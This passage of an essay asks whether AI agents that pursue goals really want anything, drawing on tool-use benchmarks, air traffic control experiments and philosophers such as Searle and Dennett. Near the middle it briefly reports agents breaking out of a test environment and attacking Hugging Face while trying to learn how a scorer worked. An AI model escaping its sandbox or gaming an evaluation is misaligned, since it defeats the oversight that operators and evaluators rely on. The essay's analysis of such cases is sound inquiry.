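Jia and Li measured how predictable the next command was overall using entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. The next command had an entropy of 3.50 bits when the earlier commands were unknown, about as uncertain as a choice among 11 equally likely options. Knowing the previous command reduced this to 2.52 bits, or about six options, and knowing the previous two reduced it to 1.93 bits, or about four.

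The pattern Jia and Li call "inertia" could be habit, as the name suggests, but a perfectly goal-directed agent would often follow the same order. After entering a room, for example, it would need to look around to find out what is there. AutoTool's results fit either explanation. When the program chose some of the calls, the agent's progress score barely changed, from 0.716 to 0.708, as it would whether the program had copied a sensible routine or a harmless habit.

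Psychologists separate habits from goal-directed actions by making the usual result worthless and seeing whether the action continues. In a 2011 study, David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues gave cinema-goers either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh, even though they liked it less. People without the habit ate less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh.

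A similar test in ScienceWorld would include a full description of the room in the result of `go_to`, so that looking around gave the agent no new information. If the agent still looked around nearly 90% of the time, habit would be the better explanation. Jia and Li were trying to save computation and did not run this test.

### Calling a tool when none is needed

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks for which a tool was available but often unnecessary. The 18 types of task involve calculation, factual knowledge or following a procedure step by step, at three levels of difficulty. For example, most models can multiply 235 by 48 without a tool, but they need one to look up a fact about an event that the researchers invented.

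The six models, with 1.7 to 70 billion weights, called tools far more often than necessary. The largest, Llama 3.3, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Adding an instruction to use tools "only if necessary" made almost no difference. Telling the models that tools were expensive reduced the number of calls, including useful ones. For a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, making one fewer call per task on average would lower accuracy by about 17 percentage points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones. Llama 3.3 lost almost no accuracy under the same instruction.

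Extra calls on easy tasks are weak evidence that a model lacks a goal. The default instructions did not penalize calls, so a model aiming only at the right answer might reasonably check. Dropping a call that the answer depends on, or making extra calls that hurt performance, is more troubling. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) reports that four of seven models made redundant web searches and performed worse.

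A lack of information about whether a task needs a tool does not seem to explain the extra calls. Sun and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations before the model writes anything, to predict whether the model would fail a task without a tool. Given one task that needed a tool and one that did not, the probe ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model.

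Sun and colleagues then had software begin the model's response with a sentence based on the probe's prediction, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool". Tool calls fell by 38%, while accuracy fell by only 1.7%. They conclude that the models already know when they need a tool and fail to act on it. "Know" may be too strong, because a probe can pick up information that the model does not use. But the models did contain the information, and by default their choices did not follow it closely.

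### Recovering when a tool fails

Failures provide a better test of goal-direction. When a familiar step stops working, an agent pursuing an outcome should look for another way to reach it, while one that only repeats familiar sequences has little to guide its next action.

*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 830 questions about databases, each with at least two separate solutions among 4,450 available functions. The software disabled the first function an agent tried but left another solution available. Every model did worse when this happened, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Their performance still fell when the researchers put all the necessary functions in the context, so difficulty searching for tools explains only part of the drop. Larger models answered more questions but also did worse when a function failed.

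*Bench2Robust* (2026) distinguishes failures that call for retrying, switching tools or giving up. When Wang and colleagues disabled every solution, some models recognised that the task had become impossible, while others kept trying until they ran out of turns.

More recent models have similar difficulties. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, ran nine models through 400 tasks and made selected tools fail. Some failures produced an error message, and others a plausible but wrong result, such as a negative number of items in stock. A failure could affect only the first call or last for the whole task. The researchers ran everything twice, once with a standard prompt and once with one that warned the model about failures. The table gives the percentage of tasks that two of the models completed.

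| Type of failure | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude, with warning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 | 76.3 | 71.3 | 68.8 |
| Error message, first call only | 49.0 | 75.5 | 59.8 | 65.3 |
| Error message, permanent | 27.0 | 39.5 | 30.0 | 42.5 |
| Wrong result, first call only | 5.8 | 27.8 | 6.8 | 43.3 |
| Wrong result, permanent | 6.0 | 25.3 | 9.0 | 34.0 |

Wrong tool results hurt performance the most, but they are a poor test of whether a model has a goal. A model that accepts a false result has no reason to try another tool, so it may fail because of something like a false belief even if its goal is intact.

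Error messages are more informative because the model can see that something went wrong. After a permanent failure with an error message, Claude completed 27% of tasks with the standard prompt. A quarter of the tasks had no alternative, and success on those meant stopping properly. When the failure affected only the first call, the warning raised Claude's success rate from 49% to 75.5%, almost as high as when nothing failed. The warning added no tools, so Claude must already have had much of the ability it needed to recover.

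Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested the effect of presentation more directly. They kept the content of the error feedback fixed and varied how it reached 13 open models. The right response was to repeat the call when the server was busy, correct it when a field was empty, and stop and tell the user when permission was refused.

How an error was presented affected what the models did next. When a temporary error stayed in its usual place in the tool result, five of six models with 7 to 35 billion weights repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of the five never repeated it. When software deleted the failed call and its error from the context, Llama models showed what Woo and colleagues call a "severe stopping failure". Keeping the call and the error, and adding a note in a new user message, avoided this failure. Identical input always produced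 identical output, so random sampling cannot explain the differences.

Woo and colleagues also tried this format on tasks from Zhu and colleagues' test. The format raised success after error messages by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion weights and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. Some of that gain may come from advice in the note, such as retrying the call. On another set of 24 tasks, the format made no measurable difference.

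People are sensitive to presentation too. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people how to respond to a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they described one programme as saving 200 people, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When they described the same programme as letting 400 die, only 22% did. We would not normally conclude that these people did not want to save lives. Similarly, a model's sensitivity to where an error appears does not rule out its having a goal, although it makes the model less reliable at achieving one.

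### Sounding like a controller

*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* reports that wording strongly affected radio dialogue. Nine models each wrote the controller's replies over 36 exchanges for a sightseeing flight around San Francisco Bay. The pilot's lines came from a transcript of the real flight. The researchers tried five prompts, ranging from a simple statement of the role to a long list of rules and examples.

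They compared the replies with what the human controller had said, using several measures. One of these, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come in between. In its common form, the score is

$$F = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

where $L$ is the length of that series and $m$ and $n$ are the lengths of the two texts. Identical texts score 1, and texts with no words in common score 0.

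ROUGE-L can score a dangerous instruction higher than a correct one. Suppose the human controller said, "NORTH42, descend and maintain flight level three four zero", which means 34,000 feet. If a model wrote "NORTH42, climb and maintain flight level three six zero", it would match seven of the nine words in order and score 0.78. If it wrote "NORTH42, go down to 34 thousand feet", it would match only the callsign and score about 0.13.

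The best average score was only 0.31, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but several different replies can be correct, so the score does not measure how often the model made the right decision. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.5 rate a selection of replies on a scale of 1 to 5. The models averaged about 4.1 for their use of callsigns and for conciseness, but only 2.1 for operational correctness. A human expert who rated 180 of the replies scored them about a point higher but also gave correctness the lowest score. The expert could see GPT-5.5's ratings, which probably increased the agreement.

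More detailed prompts did not help. When the models also had a transcript of another flight as an example, the simplest prompt scored 0.244 and the most detailed one 0.159. With the detailed prompt, models began answering "Roger" when the pilot needed an instruction. Each "Roger" stayed in the context and made another more likely. In one case, a model said "Roger" three times in a row and failed to hand the flight over to the next control tower. When the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with the human controller's, it handed the flight over correctly and gave the right radio frequency.

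This kind of copying also appears in tool use. Woo and colleagues cite a study of very small models in which a record of a failed call raised the probability of repeating that call from 0.06 to 0.54. In both cases, the earlier text influenced the next action even though the task gave no reason to repeat that text.

The researchers conclude that models often sound like air traffic controllers without making correct decisions, and that current models should stay outside the control loop. But these models had no tools, radar or live traffic data. A human controller who could hear the pilot but not see the traffic would also make mistakes, even if she wanted to keep the aircraft apart. The study is good evidence that fluent radio speech is a poor guide to competence, but much weaker evidence about whether the models had a goal.

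### A missing goal or a missing skill

These failures may mean that the models have no goal and continue familiar patterns of text, which look purposeful when they happen to suit the task. Or the models may be directed at the right outcome but lack the information or skill to achieve it, like a learner driver who wants to cross a junction but stalls.

Nobody can look up a language model's goal in its code to settle whether its tool choices follow the task or the wording, though looking up the goal is sometimes possible with older kinds of software. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) tested two agents of the older kind, Hawk and Falcon, in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*. Hawk follows rules that its developers based on interviews with experts. Falcon searches for flight paths that meet written requirements for safety, efficiency and height on leaving the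 airspace.

Instructors graded both agents on three 30-minute simulator exams from the basic course at NATS, a British air traffic control provider, which follows legal requirements for training human controllers. In January 2025, they rated Falcon satisfactory only in coordination, which includes delivering aircraft to the next sector at the agreed heights, and Hawk in no category. After Hawk's developers revised the rules, instructors rated it satisfactory in coordination, planning and controlling in August. They never rated either agent satisfactory in safety.

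Yet Falcon never let two aircraft get too close. The instructors were stricter and wanted each instruction to leave the aircraft safe even if the controller gave no more instructions and a pilot responded slowly. Falcon had not ensured this in several situations. Its own safety requirement was close to the instructors' standard but not the same. Since Falcon had a safety requirement and kept the aircraft apart, neither a missing goal nor simple clumsiness describes its failure well. A language model told to keep aircraft 5 miles apart could fall short in the same way.

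When a language model seems to lack an ability in one situation, it helps to check whether the ability appears in another. Claude improved after Zhu and colleagues' warning, which suggests that it often had the skill to recover but did not use it. But the improvement does not show that Claude already had the goal before the warning. Claude may have learned from the warning that tools can fail, or it may have taken the warning as an instruction to look for alternatives, in which case the warning supplied part of the goal.

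Llama 3.3 is harder to fit into either reading. When Sun and colleagues asked it to reason before acting, its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%, because it wrote that it would call a tool but never produced a valid call. It could make valid calls with the default prompt, and it identified the right action in its reasoning. The request for reasoning seems to have disrupted the step from identifying the action to making the call.

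A more direct experiment would change the goal but keep the tools and information the same. Suppose the air traffic model often fails to keep aircraft apart. If it is just as bad at bringing two air-show aircraft into formation, poor skill is a likely explanation for both. If it manages the formation easily, its failures to keep aircraft apart look more like the result of a weak or missing goal than of poor skill. The comparison would be fair only if the two tasks were about equally hard, a problem that formal measures of goal-directedness try to address.

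## Why do some hold that an AI given a goal has no desire?

Suppose the operators ran that comparison, and the air traffic model kept airliners apart when told to, brought the air-show aircraft together when told to, and found another instruction to give whenever a pilot refused the first. Some philosophers and computer scientists would still say that it wants nothing. They have at least five arguments for this, which rule out different kinds of wanting, so someone can accept one and reject the rest.

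### Motives that only an observer supplies

The philosopher John Searle argues that machines have no desires because nothing psychological is going on inside them, though engineers design them to behave as if it were. He made this argument in "What Your Computer Can't Know", an October 2014 review in The New York Review of Books of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and another book. Bostrom's book is about the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. Searle writes that such machines would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". On his view, a person could program robots to kill people, but the robots could not set out to do it from desires of their own. The main passage is quoted in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, a reply from MIRI, a research institute that shares Bostrom's worries.

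Searle distinguishes features of the world that exist regardless of observers, such as a mountain's height, from features that depend on them, such as a banknote's value as money. He puts a machine's computation in the second group. The voltages in a chip change whether or not anyone is watching, but they amount to a calculation only for someone who can interpret them as one. Woodruff, in *John R. Searle, "What Your Computer Can't Know" (2014)*, a reader's note on the review, takes this to mean that a computer can't really compute anything alone. If that holds for adding two numbers, it should also hold for aiming to keep aircraft 5 miles apart. The electronics change state and the pilot hears an instruction to descend, but the supervisor is the one who wants the aircraft kept apart.

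He also holds that a real motive requires consciousness, though elsewhere he allowed unconscious mental states if they were of a kind that could become conscious. So on his view, the human controller can still want to keep aircraft apart while she is asleep, because that desire could become conscious. He thinks nothing in a computer could become conscious, which would rule out unconscious desires in a computer too.

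In John Searle's best-known argument about computers, published in 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook that tells him which Chinese characters to send out in reply to those that come in. People outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but the man understands none of it. The same argument applies to wanting. If the incoming symbols encoded radar positions and the outgoing ones encoded instructions to pilots, a good rulebook would keep the aircraft apart. The man would be doing everything an air traffic control computer does, but he could hardly want to separate the aircraft, because he wouldn't know that any were involved.

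The usual answer is that the man is only one component, and the understanding, or the wanting, might belong to the whole room. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This reply works only if the man could not have a second set of aims that he knew nothing about, and anyone's intuition about that is hard to trust. A language model with 70 billion weights performs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so a 30-token tool call takes about 4.2 trillion operations. At one operation a second, the man would need about 130,000 years to produce the call telling the northbound flight to descend.

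The claim about observers is easier to attack. If a state inside the model tracked converging flights and caused the instructions, it would do so even if nobody read the log. Searle could answer that the physical causes are real but that people interpret the state as being about aircraft, since someone could interpret the same numbers as share prices. But only the aircraft interpretation would help predict what happens when researchers alter the state, and that difference doesn't depend on an observer.

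Searle's opponents mostly avoid the question of whether the motives are real. As MIRI notes, Bostrom defines superintelligence without taking a position on consciousness. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, replying to similar criticism from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, wrote that his main concern was the ability to make high-quality decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness". This is a good answer to Searle's reassurance about danger, because a system that sends two airliners towards each other is just as dangerous if it has no motives, but it doesn't show that the system has a desire.

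Even if Searle is right on every point, the system still directs its behaviour toward a goal. He grants that machines can behave as if they had a psychology, and when the supervisor says the system "wants" something in the least demanding sense, she is describing its behaviour. He would reject her stronger claims because he denies that any state of the machine could be a real desire, let alone one that the machine felt or that was its own.

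### Goals without anything at stake

In *What Does AI Want?*, Maarten Boudry, a philosopher who writes about evolution, calls it an unfortunate accident of language that people use the word "goal" for two different things. He says evolved creatures have drives that persist across contexts, that they can't negotiate away, and that come with a sense of self and an impulse to preserve it, whereas a programmed goal is narrow, depends on the context and involves no self. By this standard, the air traffic model has a goal only in the second sense, because its target of 5 miles this morning could be replaced by a wedding budget this afternoon.

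Boudry bases the difference on whether something stands to gain, not on feeling. His example is a moth whose wing pattern deceives predators. The moth doesn't know it is deceiving anything, and its genes have no conscious intentions, but Boudry still counts this as deception because the genes spread when the trick works. He argues that a deployed chatbot has no such stake, since its future copies don't depend on whether it fools anyone. When a chatbot seems to deceive for its own ends, he sees only an appearance of deception, much as a chatbot that declares its undying love shows only an appearance of romance.

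A collision would leave the air traffic model's weights unchanged, so in this sense the model has no stake in preventing one. But a stake in reproduction seems to explain where desires came from better than it explains what they are. The human controller's genes gain little from the safety of strangers on planes, and plenty of people want things, such as a life in a monastery, that make them less likely to have descendants.

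Philosophers test this kind of theory with a thought experiment from 1987, in which Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical copy of him. The copy has no parents and no evolutionary history. If it walked out of the swamp and drank from the first tap it found, most people would say that it wanted water. Davidson concluded that the copy would have no thoughts at all, so the case doesn't refute Boudry, but accepting Boudry's view means rejecting what most people would say about the copy.

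Another objection is that training is also a kind of selection, since it strengthens whatever tendencies earn reward. Boudry anticipates this by quoting the engineer Eric Drexler, who says that selection in machine learning acts on parameters and training procedures, not on "whole systems facing survival pressures". Boudry compares AI development to the breeding of domestic animals. But a dog bred to retrieve ducks for someone else plainly wants to retrieve them, so serving another's purpose is compatible with desire. The example doesn't show that breeding alone could produce a desire where there was none, because dogs inherited their basic drives from wolves, whereas AI systems have been under what Boudry calls "total domestication" from the start.

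The psychologist Steven Pinker can seem to agree with Boudry. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, an essay from a 2019 collection, he writes that "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." Intelligence finds means to a goal, but the goal has to come from elsewhere. He argues that human reasoning comes with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources because natural selection is competitive. It would be a mistake to expect the same goals in every intelligent system. Making an air traffic model cleverer would not by itself make it want to control the airlines.

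But the air traffic model already has a goal, because the operators gave it one, and its behavior fits Pinker's definition of purpose. He explains purpose as the control of operations to change the world, guided by the difference between the world's current state and a goal state. The projection shows the flights passing 1.4 nautical miles apart, and the goal is at least 5, so the difference is 3.6. The model sends an instruction and checks again until the conflict is gone. Pinker's argument shows that desires don't follow from intelligence alone, but a machine that has been given a goal could still have a desire.

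The simpler view that wanting requires feeling is convincing for thirst, but less so for the controller's desire to have someone repair the runway lights by Thursday, which may guide her week without her feeling anything. Anyone who holds the simpler view needs an argument that such unfelt desires still depend on a capacity for feeling. Boudry can't make that argument, because the moth passes his own test without feeling anything.

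His argument is most useful to the engineer, who says that the aim is not the system's own. It rules out a self for which the outcome matters, but it does not dispute that the system steers, and it is compatible with an internal state that represents separation as the goal.

### An aim on loan and a machine at rest

Boudry writes that if nobody asks AI systems anything, "they'll just sit there impassively until the end of time." He quotes the AI scholar Jerry Kaplan, who sees no reason to believe that even a superintelligent machine would do anything except wait for input. In *AI & The Future Of Civilization* (2016), the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram similarly says that people contribute goals and technology automates their execution. He thinks there is no real path to automating the invention of goals. These remarks suggest that all the wanting in the air traffic case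 belongs to the operators, because they supplied the aim and nothing would happen without them.

Getting a goal from someone else is weak evidence that an AI has no desire, since an employee can adopt an employer's aim. Wolfram himself traces people's goals to their personal history, their culture and the history of their civilisation, none of which they chose.

The comparison with an employee has limits. A taxi driver taking a passenger to the station is really trying to get there, even if she has no interest in stations, because she wants the fare or wants to do her job well. If the passenger changes his mind halfway, she changes course, but her reason for driving stays the same. The model also follows each new instruction, but it isn't obvious that it has a similar underlying reason. One candidate is its tendency, learned in training, to carry out instructions. If that tendency counts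 as an aim, keeping aircraft apart is only a temporary goal that serves it. The engineer would then be right that the system has no lasting interest in keeping aircraft apart, but possibly wrong that it has no aim of its own.

The fact that a model does nothing until prompted is weaker evidence that it lacks desires than it seems. A desire can persist when no one is acting on it. An air traffic controller still wants aircraft kept apart while she is asleep. Unlike the model, she will wake up and go to work without being prompted, but a timer that kept restarting the model would remove this difference. It would be strange if a few lines of scheduling code gave desires to a system that had none. Waiting for input shows a lack of initiative, which developers can add or remove.

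A commenter on Boudry's essay cites a July 2026 incident as functional self-preservation. Agents built on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face over a weekend. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found instead that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. If so, they were pursuing something close to their assigned task by a route nobody had assigned. Such behaviour is far from passive, but it requires no aim beyond the task.

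Still, the sugar cube shows only that a dormant system may have a disposition. The only disposition the air traffic model demonstrably has between runs is to follow whichever instruction is in the text. A sleeping controller's desire to keep aircraft apart doesn't depend on a written instruction. But if the operators delete the model's instruction while it is idle, then as far as anyone can tell from its behaviour, it no longer has any preference for keeping them apart.

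So the engineer can fairly use this argument against the claim that the aim of separation is the system's own. The argument has no bearing on whether the system steers, or has an internal state that represents the goal, while it runs. It also has no bearing on whether the system feels anything, since a creature that only others could wake could still feel thirsty when awake.

### A calculation over tokens

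The model produced every token in the instruction to descend by arithmetic on the context and the weights. Nothing in that arithmetic is labelled "want", so some computer scientists conclude that the word adds nothing to the explanation.

In *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow bases his argument on the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. It reads input, uses memory and follows simple instructions. Fortnow says it has no desires because following instructions is all it does. He was responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. On his reading, they first argue that people can reason about AI as though it had desires, then treat those desires as real.

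Fortnow accepts that simple instructions can produce behaviour nobody can foresee. Rice's theorem implies that no general method can predict from a program's code what its output will be like. But he argues that our failure to understand a program is not evidence that it wants something. If an AI seems to pursue a goal, he says, that is a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency.

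In Communications of the ACM, Robin K. Hill looks for the place where a desire could be. When a printer produces one blank page after another, she points out, nobody thinks that it is driven to consume all the paper. She says the same of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players: people say that it wants to win, but it doesn't. Programmers can certainly write a function called `DESIRE` or `GOAL`. Hill wants to know what could produce a goal in the first place, and she goes through the parts of a Turing machine in search of it:

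- If the desire is data on the machine's tape, its presence there is exactly what needs explaining.
- If it is one of the machine's internal states, something must have put that state into the design.
- A random change to a bit could create a new goal, but willing something is deliberate and a random change isn't.
- Properties that seem to emerge from the whole machine are, she says, ones that people project onto it from outside.
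- A running process might be a better candidate, but a Turing machine is a definition of actions and doesn't perform them.

This search is careful, but a similar search of the controller's brain would also find nothing. Her desire to keep aircraft apart is presumably some state of her neurons. Something such as her upbringing or training put it there, and a random change to a neuron would be no more deliberate than a random change to a bit. If a desire must come from an earlier act of will that nothing else produced, people have no desires either. Hill ends by asking how a Turing machine fails to hold volition, which she treats as an open question.

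Her printer is a better example than her search because it would keep producing blank pages whether or not anyone needed them, so it isn't working towards any outcome. The air traffic model is also purely mechanical, but it changes what it does to bring about an outcome, and it sends no instruction when the flights are already 12 miles apart.

Commenters on Computational Complexity raised the same difficulty, asking whether human brains do something fundamentally different from computation. Fortnow could answer that they do. Searle, for example, thought that brains produce consciousness through their particular biology. But Fortnow's argument would then depend on a claim about brains, and the observation that the model calculates would add little to it.

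Wolfram (2017), in *Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, says that we can describe a falling rock as obeying a law of motion or as achieving the goal of reaching lower potential energy. Machines and brains can also be described in both ways, and people tend to choose the goal when the rules are complicated and the goal is simple. Wolfram Science's *Possible purposes [for systems]* makes the more general point that we tend to talk of purpose only when it describes some aspect of behaviour more simply than a direct account would.

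This is a reason to keep the word. Attributing a goal to the rock adds nothing, because the law of motion is already short. For the air traffic model, the direct account of one tool call is 4.2 trillion operations long. Suppose someone asks what will happen if the northbound pilot refuses to descend. Using the arithmetic alone, they could find out only by performing the next few trillion operations. Someone who thinks that the system is trying to keep the flights apart can answer at once that it will probably turn one of them or move the eastbound flight instead. The same short description would also fit a model with different weights, even if the two models' arithmetic had nothing in common. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made this kind of usefulness central to his theory of belief and desire.

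Wolfram put related questions to Yudkowsky in November 2024 on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, in a conversation of more than four hours titled *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk*. The contents list in New Savanna's *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk [Machine Learning Street Talk]* (2024) places AI motivation and anthropomorphism about an hour and a half in, and explanations by purpose and by mechanism some 13 minutes later. One listener's account, *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, describes Wolfram as stuck at first on what "wanting" is and whether the word treats machines as people. They later found common ground in a more abstract idea of systems that steer towards goals. Another listener, in a comment on that account, recalled Yudkowsky complaining that he was reporting a forest fire and Wolfram was asking him to define fire.

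Yudkowsky could give up the word because his argument about danger depends only on steering. The supervisor can also give it up if she only wants to predict the system. If she means that the system has an aim of its own, she can't replace the word with "steering".

According to Machine Learning Street Talk, Wolfram also questioned whether AI systems would necessarily develop the goal-directed behaviour that Yudkowsky fears. Evidence could settle that doubt, because it concerns what machines will do. The argument from mechanism, by contrast, doesn't distinguish between the four senses of "want". Either being a calculation is enough to exclude all four, which would exclude them in people too if brains compute, or all four remain open.

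### A part with no actor behind it

Chatbots often write that they want things. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds offered an influential account of such sentences in *Role play with large language models* (2023). When developers open the context with a description of a helpful assistant, the model continues the text in that character. On this account, an expressed want belongs to the character, as a wish for revenge belongs to Hamlet, and the model that produces the words has no wants of its own.

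They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot says it has thought of an object, answers yes or no to questions, and names the object when the player gives up. If the player regenerates that last answer from the same text, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. A person would have had one object in mind throughout, but the model had only produced the kind of text such a person would write. A current model that writes out hidden reasoning could write the object down there at the start, so a fair version of the test today would have to rule that out.

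Suppose the air traffic model writes, "I want these two well clear of each other." The operators' instruction in effect gave it the role of a controller, and controllers say such things. If the model were run again from the same text, it might write that it is worried about the northbound flight, or send its instruction without expressing any attitude. So the sentence is poor evidence that the model has a desire. Some philosophers go further and deny that a language model means anything by what it writes.

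A model's actions can have real effects without showing that it has a desire, just as a falling rock can do damage without wanting anything. The effects are still the obvious objection to the view that the model is only playing a character. When an actor on stage orders a flight to descend, no aircraft moves, but the model's call reaches a real pilot. Shanahan and colleagues make a similar point, warning that a chatbot playing a character who fears for its survival could do as much harm as a person who really did. These cases show that role play can be dangerous, which both sides already accept, but not that the model wants anything.

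A better reply is that some things can't be merely pretended. Someone who plays the part of a chess master and wins every game has played chess well, whatever he was thinking. Similarly, a model that plays a controller and keeps finding ways to separate aircraft as circumstances change is steering towards separation. Whether it has an internal state that represents the goal is a question for research on its activations, since a model could represent a character's goal and act on it. The role-play account does weaken the evidence for feelings, because an actor can play a starving man without being hungry, and a model can use the words for a character's feelings without having them.

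It is harder to say whether the aim belongs to the system. Saying that a human actor "is only playing a controller" implies that she has other aims of her own, such as getting through the scene, and that she would drop the part if the theatre caught fire. Shanahan and colleagues describe no such performer behind the chatbot's character. If they are right, the air traffic model has no other aims that could make it abandon the part, and the controller's aim is the only one present while the role lasts. The engineer can still say that an aim was never the system's own if it disappears when the operators rewrite the opening text. To defend that, he would have to show that the aim does disappear and that training has left no preference in the weights that recurs across roles.

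## Why do others hold that pursuing an outcome is enough for wanting it?

The supervisor could reply that the engineer asks for too much. By treating the system as wanting to keep the aircraft apart, she can predict what it will do about the next conflict, and she doesn't see what else wanting would have to involve. Some philosophers agree with her. Several AI researchers add that this minimal kind of wanting is enough to make a capable machine dangerous.

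### Three ways to predict a machine

The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed the best-known version of this view, beginning with his 1971 article "Intentional Systems". He distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we work from its materials and the laws of physics. In the design stance, we ignore the materials and assume that the thing will do what its designers built it to do. For example, we expect an alarm clock set for seven to ring at seven, whether it runs on a spring or a battery. In the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given what it can detect, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

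Suppose a third flight starts climbing towards 34,000 feet just as the air traffic model is about to send the northbound flight there. From the physical stance, nobody could calculate what the model will do before the aircraft met. From the design stance, we can predict that the software will add the new radar data to the context and that the model will probably produce a valid tool call, but not which one. If we assume that the model has registered the climbing flight and wants all three kept apart, we can predict that it will pick another height or turn one of them. The intentional stance is worth using when it gives us predictions like this, which we can't get from the other stances or could get only with an absurd amount of calculation.

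Dennett thinks such success reveals something real. In his 1981 essay "True Believers", he imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone. Watching a stockbroker order 500 shares by telephone, they would foresee each movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market, and Martians who didn't notice this would have missed a pattern in the world. The pattern would be there whether or not anyone was looking for it, which gives Dennett an answer to Searle's claim that a machine's motives exist only for its observers.

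*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that the design stance is enough for hammers and ordinary programs, but that neither it nor the physical stance can explain a language model, because people can't tell the model's output from a human's. That goes too far, because the models that Blankenstein and colleagues tested chose between equivalent tools partly by where each tool appeared in a list. A rational agent has no reason to do this, so someone who knows about the bias will predict the choice better than someone who asks only what the model wants. *Tools Agents and Sycophantic Things* recommends moving between the design and intentional stances, even within one chat, which fits this evidence better.

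### Does a thermostat want warmth?

If steering towards an outcome is enough to count as wanting it, a thermostat seems to want the room at 20 degrees. The computer scientist John McCarthy wrote in 1979 that machines as simple as thermostats can have beliefs, and Searle cited this as an example of how far the theory had gone wrong.

Dennett accepts part of the objection. In "True Believers" he goes along with the idea that a thermostat has a few beliefs and even fewer desires, but calls it about as degenerate a case as could hold our attention. Describing a thermostat this way gains us very little, because "the boiler comes on below 20 degrees and goes off above 21" is just as short and lets us predict just as much.

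Dennett then asks what makes the thermostat's states about temperature. An engineer could connect the same mechanism to a float and a valve, and it would regulate the water level in a tank. But suppose we let the thermostat see whether people are shivering, control the windows, and order fuel when fuel runs low. Each addition makes it harder to use the device for another job without its behaviour becoming nonsense, and gives it another way to keep the room warm when something goes wrong. He says there is no magic moment at which such a device begins to really represent its surroundings.

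His reply therefore makes wanting a matter of degree with no definite cutoff, though it does exclude some things. We could say that a lectern wants to stay where it is and believes that standing still is the best way to do so, but this doesn't help us predict its behavior, since we already knew it would stay put.

A program that told every northbound flight to descend would be close to the thermostat. The language model is well above it, because it takes in heights, headings and pilots' remarks about turbulence, and can respond with a turn, a climb or a change of speed. How far above is an empirical question, and researchers have tried to measure it. A matter of degree will not satisfy a person who wanted a yes or no, but many ordinary words work the same way. For example, some men are plainly bald, although nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to be bald.

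The philosopher Ned Block raised a more serious difficulty in 1981. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a given length and looks up what to say next. It would behave as intelligently as a person, yet it seems to have no mind. An air traffic version would store instructions for every way an hour of traffic could unfold. Even if the hour involved only 20 decisions, each with three possible outcomes, the table would have to cover $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, sequences of events, and real traffic has vastly more.

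Dennett's usual answer to such cases is that nobody could build the machine, so anything that copes this flexibly in practice must have an inner organisation that keeps track of its surroundings. This is a convincing reason to treat flexible behaviour as evidence of that organisation. But Block was asking what is enough for having a mind, and a machine that nobody could build can still be a counterexample to a definition.

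### Interpreting chatbots

Interpretationism turns Dennett's strategy into a general theory. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) defines it as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald stress that the theory allows very simple creatures to have desires and requires no consciousness or intelligence.

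Lederman and Mahowald's own question is whether language models are cultural technologies, like photocopiers, that pass on what people have written without adding content. They first defend this idea, arguing that even new text can inherit its meaning from the human text behind it. They then raise the problem that models sometimes make up new names for new things. Suppose the air traffic model calls three converging flights "the Denver cluster" and uses the phrase in its next ten messages. Nobody has used the phrase for these flights before, so its reference can't come from a human author. If the model intended to name the flights, that intention would explain what the name refers to. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that interpretationists have a simple solution to the problem, which counts in favour of their theory but doesn't settle whether it is true.

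Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more cautious. They argue that language models meet the key conditions of several philosophical theories of internal representation. They also look at how models behave in games to assess whether the models have stable dispositions to act, and find the evidence suggestive but inconclusive.

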